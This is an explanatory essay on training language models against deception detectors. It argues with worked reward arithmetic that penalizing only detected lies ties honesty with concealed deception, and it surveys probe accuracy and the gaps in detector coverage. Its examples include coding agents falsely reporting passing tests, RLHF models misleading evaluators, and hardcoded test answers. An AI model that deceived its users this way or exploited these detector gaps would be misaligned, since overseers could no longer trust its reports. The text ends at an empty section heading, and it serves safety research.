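# Why penalizing only detected deception leaves honesty and better concealment tied in training

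## How a detector's verdict reaches the model in training

Developers who want a language model to be honest can penalize it for deception during training. A detector, which may be a person, another model or a small classifier, examines the model's answers, and the developer lowers the score of any answer the detector flags as deceptive. Developers hope this will make the model honest, but it may instead keep deceiving in ways the detector misses.

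Deception here means output that leads its reader to believe something that the model itself represents as false. This definition does not require intent. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also leave out intent in their survey *AI Deception*. They call a signal deceptive when it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action does or could benefit the sender. They distinguish deception from hallucination, such as when a model gets a date wrong because it never learned the date.

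As a running example, suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, run the tests and report back. Two tests fail, but the assistant writes that all of them pass. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI evaluator Transluce looked for this kind of overselling in 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases in 1.8% of them. In one severe case, the agent's tool for questioning the user was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent wrote up a dozen product decisions, falsely attributed them to the user, and committed them to the project as settled.

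### One training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The model is called a *policy* when viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that training changes.

In reinforcement learning the model produces answers, and something scores each of them with a number, the *reward*. The training program then needs a quantity that it can drive down, which is the *loss*. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on the subject, gives the simplest version in a few lines of code. It amounts to this:

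loss = − average of [(reward − average reward) × log(probability of the answer)]

Gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss falls when answers that earned more than the average reward become more probable and when those that earned less become less probable, so each step shifts the probabilities that way. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, takes the average over several answers to the same prompt. Its standard form also divides each reward's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which affects how strongly the step acts on an answer's probability but not whether it raises or lowers it.

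Suppose that in one such step the model answers the programmer's request four times. Three answers admit that two tests fail, and the fourth is the false report that everything passes. A grader gives each honest report a reward of 1 and the false one 1.5, because it reports success. The extra 0.5 is the *gain from deception*, g. Suppose also that the developer subtracts a *penalty*, λ = 2, from the reward for any answer that the detector flags.

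If the detector flags the false report, its reward is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the group average is 0.625. The false report is then 1.125 below average and each honest report is 0.375 above, so the training step makes the lie less probable and the honest reports more probable. If the detector does not flag the false report, it keeps its reward of 1.5 and the average is 1.125. The false report is then 0.375 above average and each honest report is 0.125 below, so the step makes the lie more probable, even though the prompt, the four answers and the algorithm are the same. The model then answers the next batch of prompts with its updated weights, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

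The detector's verdict reaches the model only as part of the reward, which is a single number. The loss doesn't include the reason for a deduction, so losing two points for bad formatting changes an answer's probability in exactly the same way as losing two points for detected lying. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their rewards produce no update, because every difference from the average is zero.

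All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so a training step that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of answers the model did not produce. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether programs contain bugs, and had to allow for this effect because rewarding the verdict "correct" on correct programs also made the models more likely to call faulty ones correct. A penalty on one kind of lie may likewise lower the probability of other kinds, or of honest answers that resemble it.

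### Why a false report can earn more

The example assumed a half-point gain, which is plausible because graders reward what looks right to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a *reward model* learns to imitate their judgments, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model is likely to miss whatever the people tend to miss.

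Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of RLHF on two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, their approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the reward models. Although nobody had set out to train these behaviors, the question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators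 thought of.

Automatic grading does not remove the problem, because some claims are harder to check than others. In Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding task, a model can call a program buggy and supply an input on which it fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. No test can confirm that a program is correct, so their reward function always rewards the verdict "correct". On a faulty program that verdict is a bluff, while an honest attempt receives a reward only if the input exposes the bug. One of their models found such an input in 73.5% of its attempts before training. If both verdicts carried a reward of 1, honesty would have averaged 0.735 and bluffing 1. Across seven conditions, no run in which honesty had the higher expected reward at the start ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Runs in which bluffing had the higher expected reward often ended that way, though some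 did not because the model got better at finding valid evidence during training.

In one setting, a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a classifier to the model's internal states before the training, and it could still identify the right answer after the model's honesty had collapsed. This suggests adding a detector, and it makes "bluffing" a fair word, because these models had not simply lost track of the truth.

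### Detectors and their mistakes

The oldest detector is a human reviewer. Reviewers can check claims against outside evidence, but they have little time and, as the RLHF experiment shows, can be fooled.

A second model can instead read the final answer, either alone or with the reasoning that many models write before answering. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 this way, instructing it to collect each claim the agent made and search the session for evidence of it. For example, if the agent said that the tests passed, Claude was to check whether it had run them. The method depends on the lie leaving a trace in the text and on the second model's judgment. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built a model that solved a programming task by hardcoding the answer to the one available test and then argued that this was reasonable.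 A weaker model accepted the solution, even though its instructions warned about this exact trick.

Other detectors read the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a simple statistical classifier, logistic regression, on activations from the model's middle layer at the end of each answer, using examples already labeled truthful or deceptive. Such a classifier does not need a trusted model of equal strength, and it cannot be persuaded by argument. But the team at FAR.AI concedes that it may pick out the wrong feature of the activations and may fail on material unlike its training examples.

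All of these detectors make mistakes in two directions. Take 1,000 test reports, 100 of them deceptive, and an invented detector with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reports | 80 (true positives) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Honest reports | 9 (false positives) | 891 | 900 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of deceptive reports that the detector flags, here 80%. The *false positive rate*, written f, is the share of honest reports it wrongly flags, here 1%. The 80 flagged deceptions count as *open deception* and the 20 missed ones as *concealed deception*, whether or not the model meant to hide anything. The nine honest reports in the bottom row lose λ, as the flagged deceptions do, so false positives lower the average reward for honest reporting as well as inconveniencing the developer.

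The two rates move together. A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. By moving the threshold, Cundy and Gleave could take their detector's TPR from about 35%, with practically no false positives, to 99.8%, with a quarter of honest answers flagged. A single TPR also leaves open whether the missed lies slipped through by chance or belong to a kind that the detector cannot recognize at all. (Usage varies: for Wen and colleagues a "false positive" is a wrong answer that a human accepts, which in the table would be a miss.)

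### Habit and strategy

An assistant may write a false test report out of habit or as a strategy. The habit forms because reports that ended with "all tests pass" did well in training, so the assistant now ends its reports that way, whoever is reading and whatever the tests showed. If it is deceiving strategically, what it reports depends on what it expects the grader to reward or the detector to catch.

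There is some evidence that a model's honesty can be strategic. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment on two saved copies of a model, one from early and one from late in its reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the copies different beliefs about what the grader rewards, then tested whether they would break an explicit promise. When the late copy believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke the promise in only 9% of cases. The belief affected the late copy's behavior much more than the early copy's, and the same gap appeared in a second task about falsifying logs. A fixed habit would not vary with the belief like this, though the result concerns one model and two tasks.

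The argument about reward is the same whether a false report comes from habit or strategy. The loss contains the probability of an answer and its reward, but no term for the motive behind it. If a habit and a strategy produce the same false report and the detector gives the same verdict on both, training pushes both in the same direction by the same rule. The verdicts can differ, however. The FAR.AI team expect that strategic deception requires the model to keep a strong internal representation of the truth it is hiding, while a reflexive denial might not. A classifier on activations could then catch the strategic deception and miss the habitual denial, but this difference would affect training only through the detector's flag.

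### Fresh answers, fixed answers and the starting model

Whether training is on-policy or off-policy also affects what the model ends up learning. *On-policy* training, such as GRPO, uses answers that the model itself has just produced, so a new way of wording a false report earns its reward as soon as the model tries it. *Off-policy* training uses a fixed set of answers. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard example, the data are pairs of answers with one marked as better, and the loss raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. The detector's verdict can therefore affect training only through how the pairs are marked beforehand. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that open models such as Olmo 3 still use DPO, while most laboratories can afford methods with higher potential performance.

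The other choice is whether to hold the model near its starting point. Developers often keep a frozen copy of it, the *reference model*, and train the policy to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. If an answer has gone from a probability of 1% to one of 10%, its share of the charge is β times the logarithm of 10, or about 0.23 when β is 0.1. The usual reason for this *KL penalty*, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, is that a policy free to chase reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. It is no longer universal. The recent training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, do without it, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*.

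Suppose a developer starts with a model that sometimes deceives, and penalizes it only for the deception that a detector flags. The model can avoid the penalty either by reporting honestly or by deceiving only in ways the detector misses. If deception brings no extra reward of its own, both behaviors receive the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one gradient descent reaches. That may depend on what the detector covers, how reliably it fires, and what the starting model and the training algorithm already favor.

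## Why the honest and the undetected deceiver earn the same reward

When a developer subtracts a penalty for detected deception, the reward for an answer becomes

reward = task reward − λ × flag

The task reward is the grader's score for the work, and the flag is 1 if the detector marks the answer as deceptive and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for deception itself, so deception can lower the reward only if the detector flags it.

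Take the programmer's request again. Two tests still fail after the assistant's attempted fix, and the grader gives a task reward of 1 for the code, whatever the assistant writes about it. With λ = 3, the possible reports earn the following:

| Report | Task reward | Flag | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: two tests fail | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Concealed deception: all tests pass, in wording the detector misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
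| Open deception: all tests pass, in wording the detector flags | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Suppose that in one training step the model answers four times, producing one honest report, one concealed deception and two open deceptions. The honest report and the concealed deception each earn a reward of 1, and each open deception earns −2, so the average reward is −0.5. The first two answers are each 1.5 above the average, and the open deceptions are each 1.5 below it. The step therefore makes open deception less probable and reinforces the honest report and the concealed deception equally.

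Yudkowsky (2022) described the same split in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In point 27, he warns that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect", but he does not say how large each part is. In the group of four, the parts are equal only because the model happened to produce one answer of each kind. A model that already hides most of its lies would produce more concealed deceptions than honest reports, so the concealed deceptions would receive more of the reinforcement.

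As training continues, open deception becomes rare. Suppose the model now produces three honest reports and one concealed deception. All four earn 1, so the rewards produce no update. The same happens with one honest report and three concealed deceptions. From then on, the reward doesn't affect how often the model lies, and in both cases the developer sees four reports with full reward and no flags.

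Karnofsky (2023), in *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, described how such a record could mislead a developer. The developer notices dangerous behavior, trains against it, sees less of it and concludes that the model has become safer, when it has instead become better at deceiving. Karnofsky had in mind a model that predicts whether it will be caught and behaves well when it expects to be. The arithmetic does not depend on this strategy, since a habit of wording false reports in ways the detector misses would produce the same record.

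A larger penalty does not separate the honest report from the concealed deception. With λ = 30, the open deceptions earn −29 and the average falls to −14, so the honest report and the concealed deception are both 15 above it. The larger penalty would make open deception disappear faster, but standard GRPO cancels the extra speed because the standard deviation it divides by also grows tenfold, from 1.5 to 15. The four answers get pushes of 1, 1, −1 and −1 whatever the size of the penalty.

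The formula is also the same whether the detector reads text or activations. Byrnes (2025), in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argued that a negative reward for lying gives a model the same training signal as a negative reward for getting caught lying. His argument concerned "behaviorist" rewards, which are computed only from outward behavior and its effects. A commenter asked whether it applied equally to any imperfect reward based on internal states, since a model might produce the internal signature of sincerity without being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed. A detector that reads activations may miss fewer lies, or different ones, but the lies it misses still go unpenalized.

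### When the lie brings a gain or a cost

So far the false report has earned the same task reward as the honest one. In general it earns 1 + g, where g is the gain from deception, and as long as the detector never flags either report, the difference between them is g. The penalty λ drops out. The sign of g then decides which report training reinforces once open deception has gone:

| Gain g | Honest report earns | Concealed deception earns | In a group with two of each |
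|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No push either way |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Honest reports 0.25 below average, deceptions 0.25 above |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Honest reports 0.1 above average, deceptions 0.1 below |

The tie is exact when the grader's score does not depend on what the report claims. For example, if the training program ran the tests itself and based the reward only on the number that passed, the model would earn the same reward whether it lied or told the truth.

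The gain is positive when the grader relies on the report for information it does not check, as the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did. Training can then go through two phases. With g = 0.5 and λ = 3, the group of four earns 1, 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, for an average of −0.125. The honest report is 1.125 above average, so honesty at first becomes more common. Once open deception has disappeared, honest reports score below average and training starts to make them less common. A developer who stopped measuring after the first phase would conclude that the penalty had made the model more honest.

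When hiding the lie makes the work worse, g is negative and honesty earns more reward, even though the detector misses the lie. Wording vague enough to get past the detector may score lower on clarity. An assistant that has written that everything passes may stop working on the bug, and keeping a false account consistent takes up reasoning that could have gone into the task.

But a model does not have to lie on every prompt. Suppose that in a set of 100 prompts, a concealed lie would gain 0.5 on three and lose 0.2 on the other 97. A model that always lied would earn about 0.18 less per prompt than an honest one, while a model that lied only on the three would earn 0.015 more. The average g for lying is negative here, but the policy that earns the most reward is still deceptive.

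Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, made this argument about an imagined company that trains a very capable model on human feedback. Cotra compared honesty with "playing the training game", which means behaving in whatever way looks best to the people giving the rewards. Honesty can at most earn the same reward, and it does so only if the training data contain no situation in which the model could recognize that dishonesty would earn more. Cotra thought more careful evaluators would not remove the incentive to deceive, because the model would then do best by manipulating them. If the two strategies tied exactly, Cotra left the outcome open but had a hunch that the training game was still more likely.

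The tie in reward assumes that choosing when to lie adds no burden. A model that has to work out on each task whether it will be caught does extra reasoning, and if that reasoning is enough of a burden, a model that skips it earns more reward. Karnofsky thought such a burden was plausible for a model with a hidden long-term aim, which has to reason each time that it should please its trainers. He was not fully convinced, because a capable model might be thinking about its situation anyway.

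False positives can also break the tie. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest reports, honesty earns an average reward of 0.97 with λ = 3. Lies of the kind the detector misses earn the same reward if it also flags 1% of them by accident. If it flags fewer, those lies earn more than honesty, and raising λ widens the gap.

### How a very small difference can decide

It is hard to make g exactly zero, because g includes everything the reward adds or subtracts points for. Suppose the developer wants short answers and subtracts 0.0003 for every token (a word or a fragment of one). If admitting that two tests fail takes 40 more tokens than claiming success, the lie gains 0.012. The developer didn't mean to reward lying, and 0.012 looks negligible beside a penalty of 3.

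For an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the highest possible reward, it is not negligible. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studied how the optimal policy changes when the reward changes slightly. Xu treats writing as a sequence of choices, each adding one token to the text so far. The value of a choice is the total reward the model can still collect after making it if all later choices are optimal, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1.

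If no reward changes by more than ε, none of these values changes by more than ε / (1 − γ). A small change in reward can't make a clearly worse choice optimal, so open deception, which earns 3 less than honesty, stays out of the set of best choices. But a small change can remove choices from that set, because any difference breaks a tie.

Xu derives two results about the policy from this. When the best choice is unique, and stays unique for all nearby rewards, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. When several choices tie, the optimal policy is not unique, and for any ε > 0, some change in the reward of at most ε makes one of the tied choices the only best one. The proof slightly raises the value of that choice, then works backward to a reward function that produces the new values. A policy that had always picked another of the tied choices must now switch completely. One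 that had divided its probability evenly among m tied choices must move (m − 1)/m of it to the new best choice. If the tie is between an honest report and a concealed lie, any gain for the lie, whether 0.012 or a millionth, moves that evenly divided policy from 50% lies to 100%.

Ties like this are common. As Xu points out, a reward that is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise gives the same score to every answer that reaches the correct result. Developers sometimes add a term that favors some correct answers over others. Xu's example is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, who added a penalty of 0.0003 for each token by which a model's reasoning missed a requested length. Correct answers of different lengths no longer tied, and the models learned to keep to the requested length while still performing well. To favor honesty in the same way, a developer would need a term that distinguishes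 honest reports from undetected deception, which the detector by definition does not provide.

*Entropy regularization* removes the jump. The developer adds a bonus, with strength α, for spreading probability over many answers. If we treat a whole answer as one choice, the optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). With α = 0.1 and no gain from deception, the honest report and the concealed lie each get 50%. A gain of 0.012 raises the lie's probability to about 53%, and a gain of 0.5 raises it to 99.3%. Xu proves that, in general, the share of probability that shifts is at most the change in reward divided by 2α(1 − γ).

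The drawback is that worse answers keep some probability. With α = 1 and λ = 3, the optimal policy would still write an open deception in 2.4% of its reports, although each one lowers the reward by three points. The smoothing also doesn't favor honesty. At g = 0 the policy lies half the time, and if there are ten ways to word the concealed lie for every way to word the honest report, the lies get ten times the probability. A KL penalty smooths the policy in a similar way but, as Xu notes, breaks ties in favor of whatever the reference model already does.

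### What the theorem leaves out about training

Language models easily satisfy most of Xu's mathematical assumptions because they have a finite vocabulary and a maximum length. The important restriction is that the theorem compares optimal policies. It shows that some tiny change in reward would flip the policy, but not that any particular change a developer makes will do so. Real training starts from a particular model, takes a limited number of noisy steps and may stop far from the optimum. Xu acknowledges that the analysis is static in this sense, and that nobody has yet tested its predictions systematically.

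How fast training would approach the edge of the cliff depends on the algorithm. Suppose a group has two honest reports and two concealed deceptions, and the lie gains 0.012. Each reward is then only 0.006 from the average. Without scaling, that push is 250 times weaker than the 1.5 in the original group of four, and training might end before it had any visible effect. Standard GRPO scales the pushes up to 1 and −1, as strong as those that removed open deception, provided nothing else makes the rewards in the group vary. If some answers have better code than others, those differences dominate and the 0.012 has little influence on any single step, though its effect still adds up over many.

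Xu also trained three versions of a 72-billion-parameter model, using group-normalized rewards, eight answers per prompt, and separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests. The second version differed from the first only in a slight change to the safety reward model, and the third differed from the first only in the removal of about 200 ambiguous prompts. Both performed quite differently from the first on tests of safety and human values. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Xu describes one trained model per version, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the difference, and the experiment doesn't establish that any answers were tied to begin with. Xu also interprets OpenAI's experiment with penalties on written reasoning as a jump of this kind, but concedes that the size of the change in reward there is unknown.

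### Equal reward and unequal odds

The tie doesn't mean that training produces an honest model half the time. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the related argument that, because many more of the possible models that earn a high reward scheme than don't, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel case. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. Roughly 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992 examples, and almost none of them would get even half of the remaining problems right. If training picked at random among functions with a perfect training score, the network would fail on nearly every new problem, yet such networks do learn to add. Training can also find the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately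 trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new data. These networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would give 50%, while a normally trained network with very similar weights scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope are right that equal scores do not imply equal chances. Assigning equal chances also gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. Counting "honest" and "concealed" as two outcomes gives concealment a probability of one half, while counting every possible wording separately gives some other number. So the tie does not predict how often training ends in deception. It does imply that when training ends in honesty, the explanation must be an inductive bias rather than the reward.

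The addition example shows that gradient descent tends to find patterns that carry over to new problems. Honesty and concealed deception both carry over, so the example does not identify a bias toward either one. A model that has learned to claim success in wording the detector misses can do so on prompts it has never seen, and it will pass any new test that relies on the same detector. By contrast, a network that has only memorized its examples is exposed by the first new problem. Cundy and Gleave got honest models from some training runs and deceptive ones from others, so if there is a bias, it does not always favor the same outcome.

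How strong the bias must be depends on g. Byrnes accepts that a preference for simple rules could settle the matter if the model had no evidence either way, since "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". But he expects the model to have such evidence, because it will have broken rules undetected during training and found that this increased its reward. He also notes that reinforcement learning already teaches exceptions when they increase reward. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man learns to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

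One commenter objected that this can fail even with imperfect overseers, as long as the model cannot systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes replied that his claim was about what the model would come to want, whether or not it ever got a safe opportunity. The commenter's distinction still matters a great deal for the tie. If the detector catches a certain kind of lie even one time in ten and never flags an honest report, then with λ = 3 that kind of lie lowers the average reward by 0.3, so it ties with honesty only if it also brings a gain of 0.3.

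## What the detector misses, and whether it misses at random

If a detector misses lies only by chance, every lie still carries some risk of a penalty, but if it can't recognize a whole kind of lie, a model that tells only that kind runs no risk.

To keep these apart, let *coverage*, c, be the share of a policy's deceptions that are of a kind the detector can flag at all, and let *reliability*, q, be the chance that it flags a deception of such a kind. Measure every reward from what an honest, unflagged report earns. A deceptive report gains g and loses the penalty λ with probability cq, if we assume that the detector never flags an uncovered lie by accident. An honest report loses λ with probability f, the false positive rate. On average, deception earns g − λcq and honesty earns −λf, so honesty earns more when

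λ(cq − f) > g

With λ = 3, g = 0.5, c = 0.9, q = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the left side is 2.1 and honesty wins easily. But a model can also confine itself to lies outside the detector's coverage:

| Policy | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −3 × 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Ordinary deception | 0.5 − 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 | −1.66 |
| Deception wholly outside coverage | 0.5 − 0 | +0.5 |

Coverage depends on the policy as well as the detector, so training changes it. Suppose the model tells 100 lies, of which 90 are covered. Each covered lie earns −1.9 on average and each uncovered one +0.5, so training makes the covered lies rarer. Once training has removed 87 of the covered lies and none of the ten uncovered ones, only three of the remaining 13 are covered. The average lie now earns about −0.05, slightly more than honesty, although the detector has not changed.

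### Penalties, repetition and chance

Low reliability is easier to make up for. Suppose a reviewer who never errs checks one report in ten, chosen at random after the assistant has written it. Here c = 1, q = 0.1 and f = 0. With λ = 3, a lie earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 more than honesty, but with λ = 10 it earns 0.5 less. Repeated lying is also likely to be caught. If the checks are independent, the chance of missing 50 lies in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

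Neither remedy works on lies outside the detector's coverage. The detector misses the fiftieth such lie for the same reason it missed the first. Raising the penalty λ from 3 to 30 leaves the reward for an uncovered lie at +0.5 and, with a false-positive rate of f = 0.02, lowers the reward for honesty from −0.06 to −0.6.

Even if misses are random, a larger penalty may not help under standard GRPO, because it scales rewards by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two honest reports and two lies, the reviewer checks neither lie 81% of the time, and the scaling turns the half-point gain from lying into a push of +1 on each lie. In nearly all the other groups the reviewer catches one lie, and the scaling limits the push against it to about −1.7, however large λ is. The average push on a lie is still about +0.7, so no penalty is large enough to make lying less probable. With 64 answers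 per group, half of them lies, the reviewer catches at least one lie in about 97% of groups, and a large enough penalty does make lying less probable.

The reviewer's misses are random because nothing in a report affects whether the reviewer checks it. But a classifier gives the same activations the same score every time, so the lies it misses must differ somehow from the lies it catches. If the difference is in wording that the model can control, training can make the wording of the missed lies more common, and if it is in the prompt, the model can learn to lie only on prompts where the classifier tends to miss. A miss rate of 20% acts like a one-in-five chance only as long as nothing the model can detect or change predicts the verdict.

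As before, false positives break an exact tie in favor of concealment. With g = 0, λ = 3 and f = 0.02, the honest policy receives an average penalty of 0.06 per answer, while the fully concealed policy receives none.

False positives can be systematic too. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play honest and deceptive characters, and built detectors from the difference between the average activations of the two groups. One detector, built from characters who either claimed or disclaimed knowledge, flagged nearly every reply containing "I do not know", whether or not it was true. Training against that detector would penalize honest admissions of ignorance along with false ones, and the model might learn to stop admitting when it doesn't know something.

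### Adding a second detector

A developer can run two detectors and penalize an answer if either one flags it. If each misses 20% of lies and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same lies, together they still miss 20%, so the second detector catches nothing new. It may still do harm, because if each wrongly flags a different 2% of honest answers, f doubles to 4%.

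Detectors that learned from similar examples are likely to err on the same cases. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers on activations, on answers where only the false ones followed the user's instructions. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers either "(13)" or "[11]". They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, where guessing scores 0.5.

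On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39. They had apparently learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth. The lowest-scoring probe was trained on Cundy and Gleave's data. The ninth probe scored 0.96, but it ranked truth and falsehood backwards on other tests. These scores don't show how often two probes miss the same lie, but combining the eight would probably help little against lies that obey an instruction.

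Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the instruction called for a false answer, and their new probe scored 1.00. This fixed a confusion they already knew about. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when the model played a character with false beliefs, so some other confusion remained.

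Detectors that specialize in different kinds of deception should make less similar errors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used pairs of honest and deceptive instructions to train probes for particular kinds of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment or lying under pressure. Across ten datasets, a standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. But they chose after seeing the results, and a developer does not know during training which kind of deception will come next. Running all the specialized probes at once would avoid the choice, but their false positives would accumulate.

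### Where coverage ends

A detector may not cover a deception because of the form it takes. The assistant might write "I fixed the bug, and the new test passes", which is true, and leave out the two tests that fail. The programmer is left with a false belief, although the report contains no false statement. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) deliberately limited their detectors to statements the model believes to be false, because that is easier to label than an intent to mislead. Research on human deception also focuses more on false statements. About 64% of the reports reviewed in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) studied fabrication.

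Adding omissions to the training data does not reliably close this gap. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, and on all three together. The best training set depended on the test and on which layer of the model the probe read, and the full mixture was never the best.

Coverage also depends on what the detector examines. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI researchers trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal. A monitor that questions the model gets a convincing denial that contains no sign of the lie. A monitor that also reads the model's written reasoning can do better, but only if the model mentions the goal there.

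Activations may hold evidence that never appears in the text, but a probe can extract only some of it. Al Zami and colleagues tested this on cases where the lie and the honest answer were the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On Llama, none of their character-based detectors separated the two better than random directions in the activations did. They did better with a detector built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer. It distinguished lies from honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

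The largest measured gaps come from situations missing from the training data. Moustafa and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's dataset and tested it on four kinds of lie by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model:

| What the model does | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|
| Makes false claims about itself, when told to convince the user of them | 99% |
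| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question it can answer | 76% |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 10% |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0% |

The average detection rate is 46%, but the detector catches none of the false denials in the last row. With λ = 3 and g = 0.5, those denials keep the whole 0.5, while a lie with a 46% chance of being caught would lose about 0.9 on average, ignoring false positives.

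The probe caught 99% of those lies, but with an AUROC of 0.84, it must also have flagged roughly 15% or more of the honest answers.

The activations did contain the missing information. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on half of the hazardous-knowledge examples and read it after a follow-up question about deception, it flagged 81% of the lies in the other half. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports a similar result for models fine-tuned to judge whether an answer was a lie. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in their training data but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. So new examples can extend coverage, but only to types of lie that someone has already found and labeled.

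### How accurate current detectors are

Cundy and Gleave note that activation probes have exceeded 0.99 AUROC on lies like those in their training data. Results on unfamiliar lies vary much more.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have the strongest positive results. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and some of the probes combined activations from many layers and words. They tested the probes on agents that carried out a hidden side task while doing what the user had asked. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answer "No", and read the activations. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The probes kept improving with more training data, with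 no sign of a limit. But the researchers had instructed the agents to pursue the side tasks, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that lie detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Two activation probes and a classifier based on the probabilities of yes-or-no answers had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on instructed lies, but scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained liars.

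We can put these scores into the inequality because cq − f equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 0.85, cq − f is 0.7, so a penalty of 3 outweighs any gain from lying below 2.1. At 0.65 it is 0.3, and the same penalty outweighs only gains below 0.9. At 0.50 it is zero, and no penalty, however large, makes honesty the better-rewarded choice, because the detector flags lies no more often than honest answers.

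Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of the same kinds of trained liar and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Better detectors can therefore catch much of what earlier ones missed, although simply comparing the probabilities the model assigned to a confession and a denial worked about as well on these models.

A detector can have a high AUROC and a low q, because AUROC measures only ranking and a penalty needs a yes-or-no flag. Al Zami and colleagues describe a probe that ranked false denials of hazardous knowledge well above honest answers but flagged none of the denials, because its threshold was set using answers to ordinary instructions. When they instead set the thresholds of six detectors to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

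Small errors in setting a detector's threshold can also change how much deception it appears to catch. An influential earlier study reported a true positive rate of at least 96% with 1% false positives. Cooney and colleagues found that its code had set the threshold from the scores of individual words and word fragments rather than whole answers. Correcting this lowered the rate to 73.2%.

### Why the misses are hard to count

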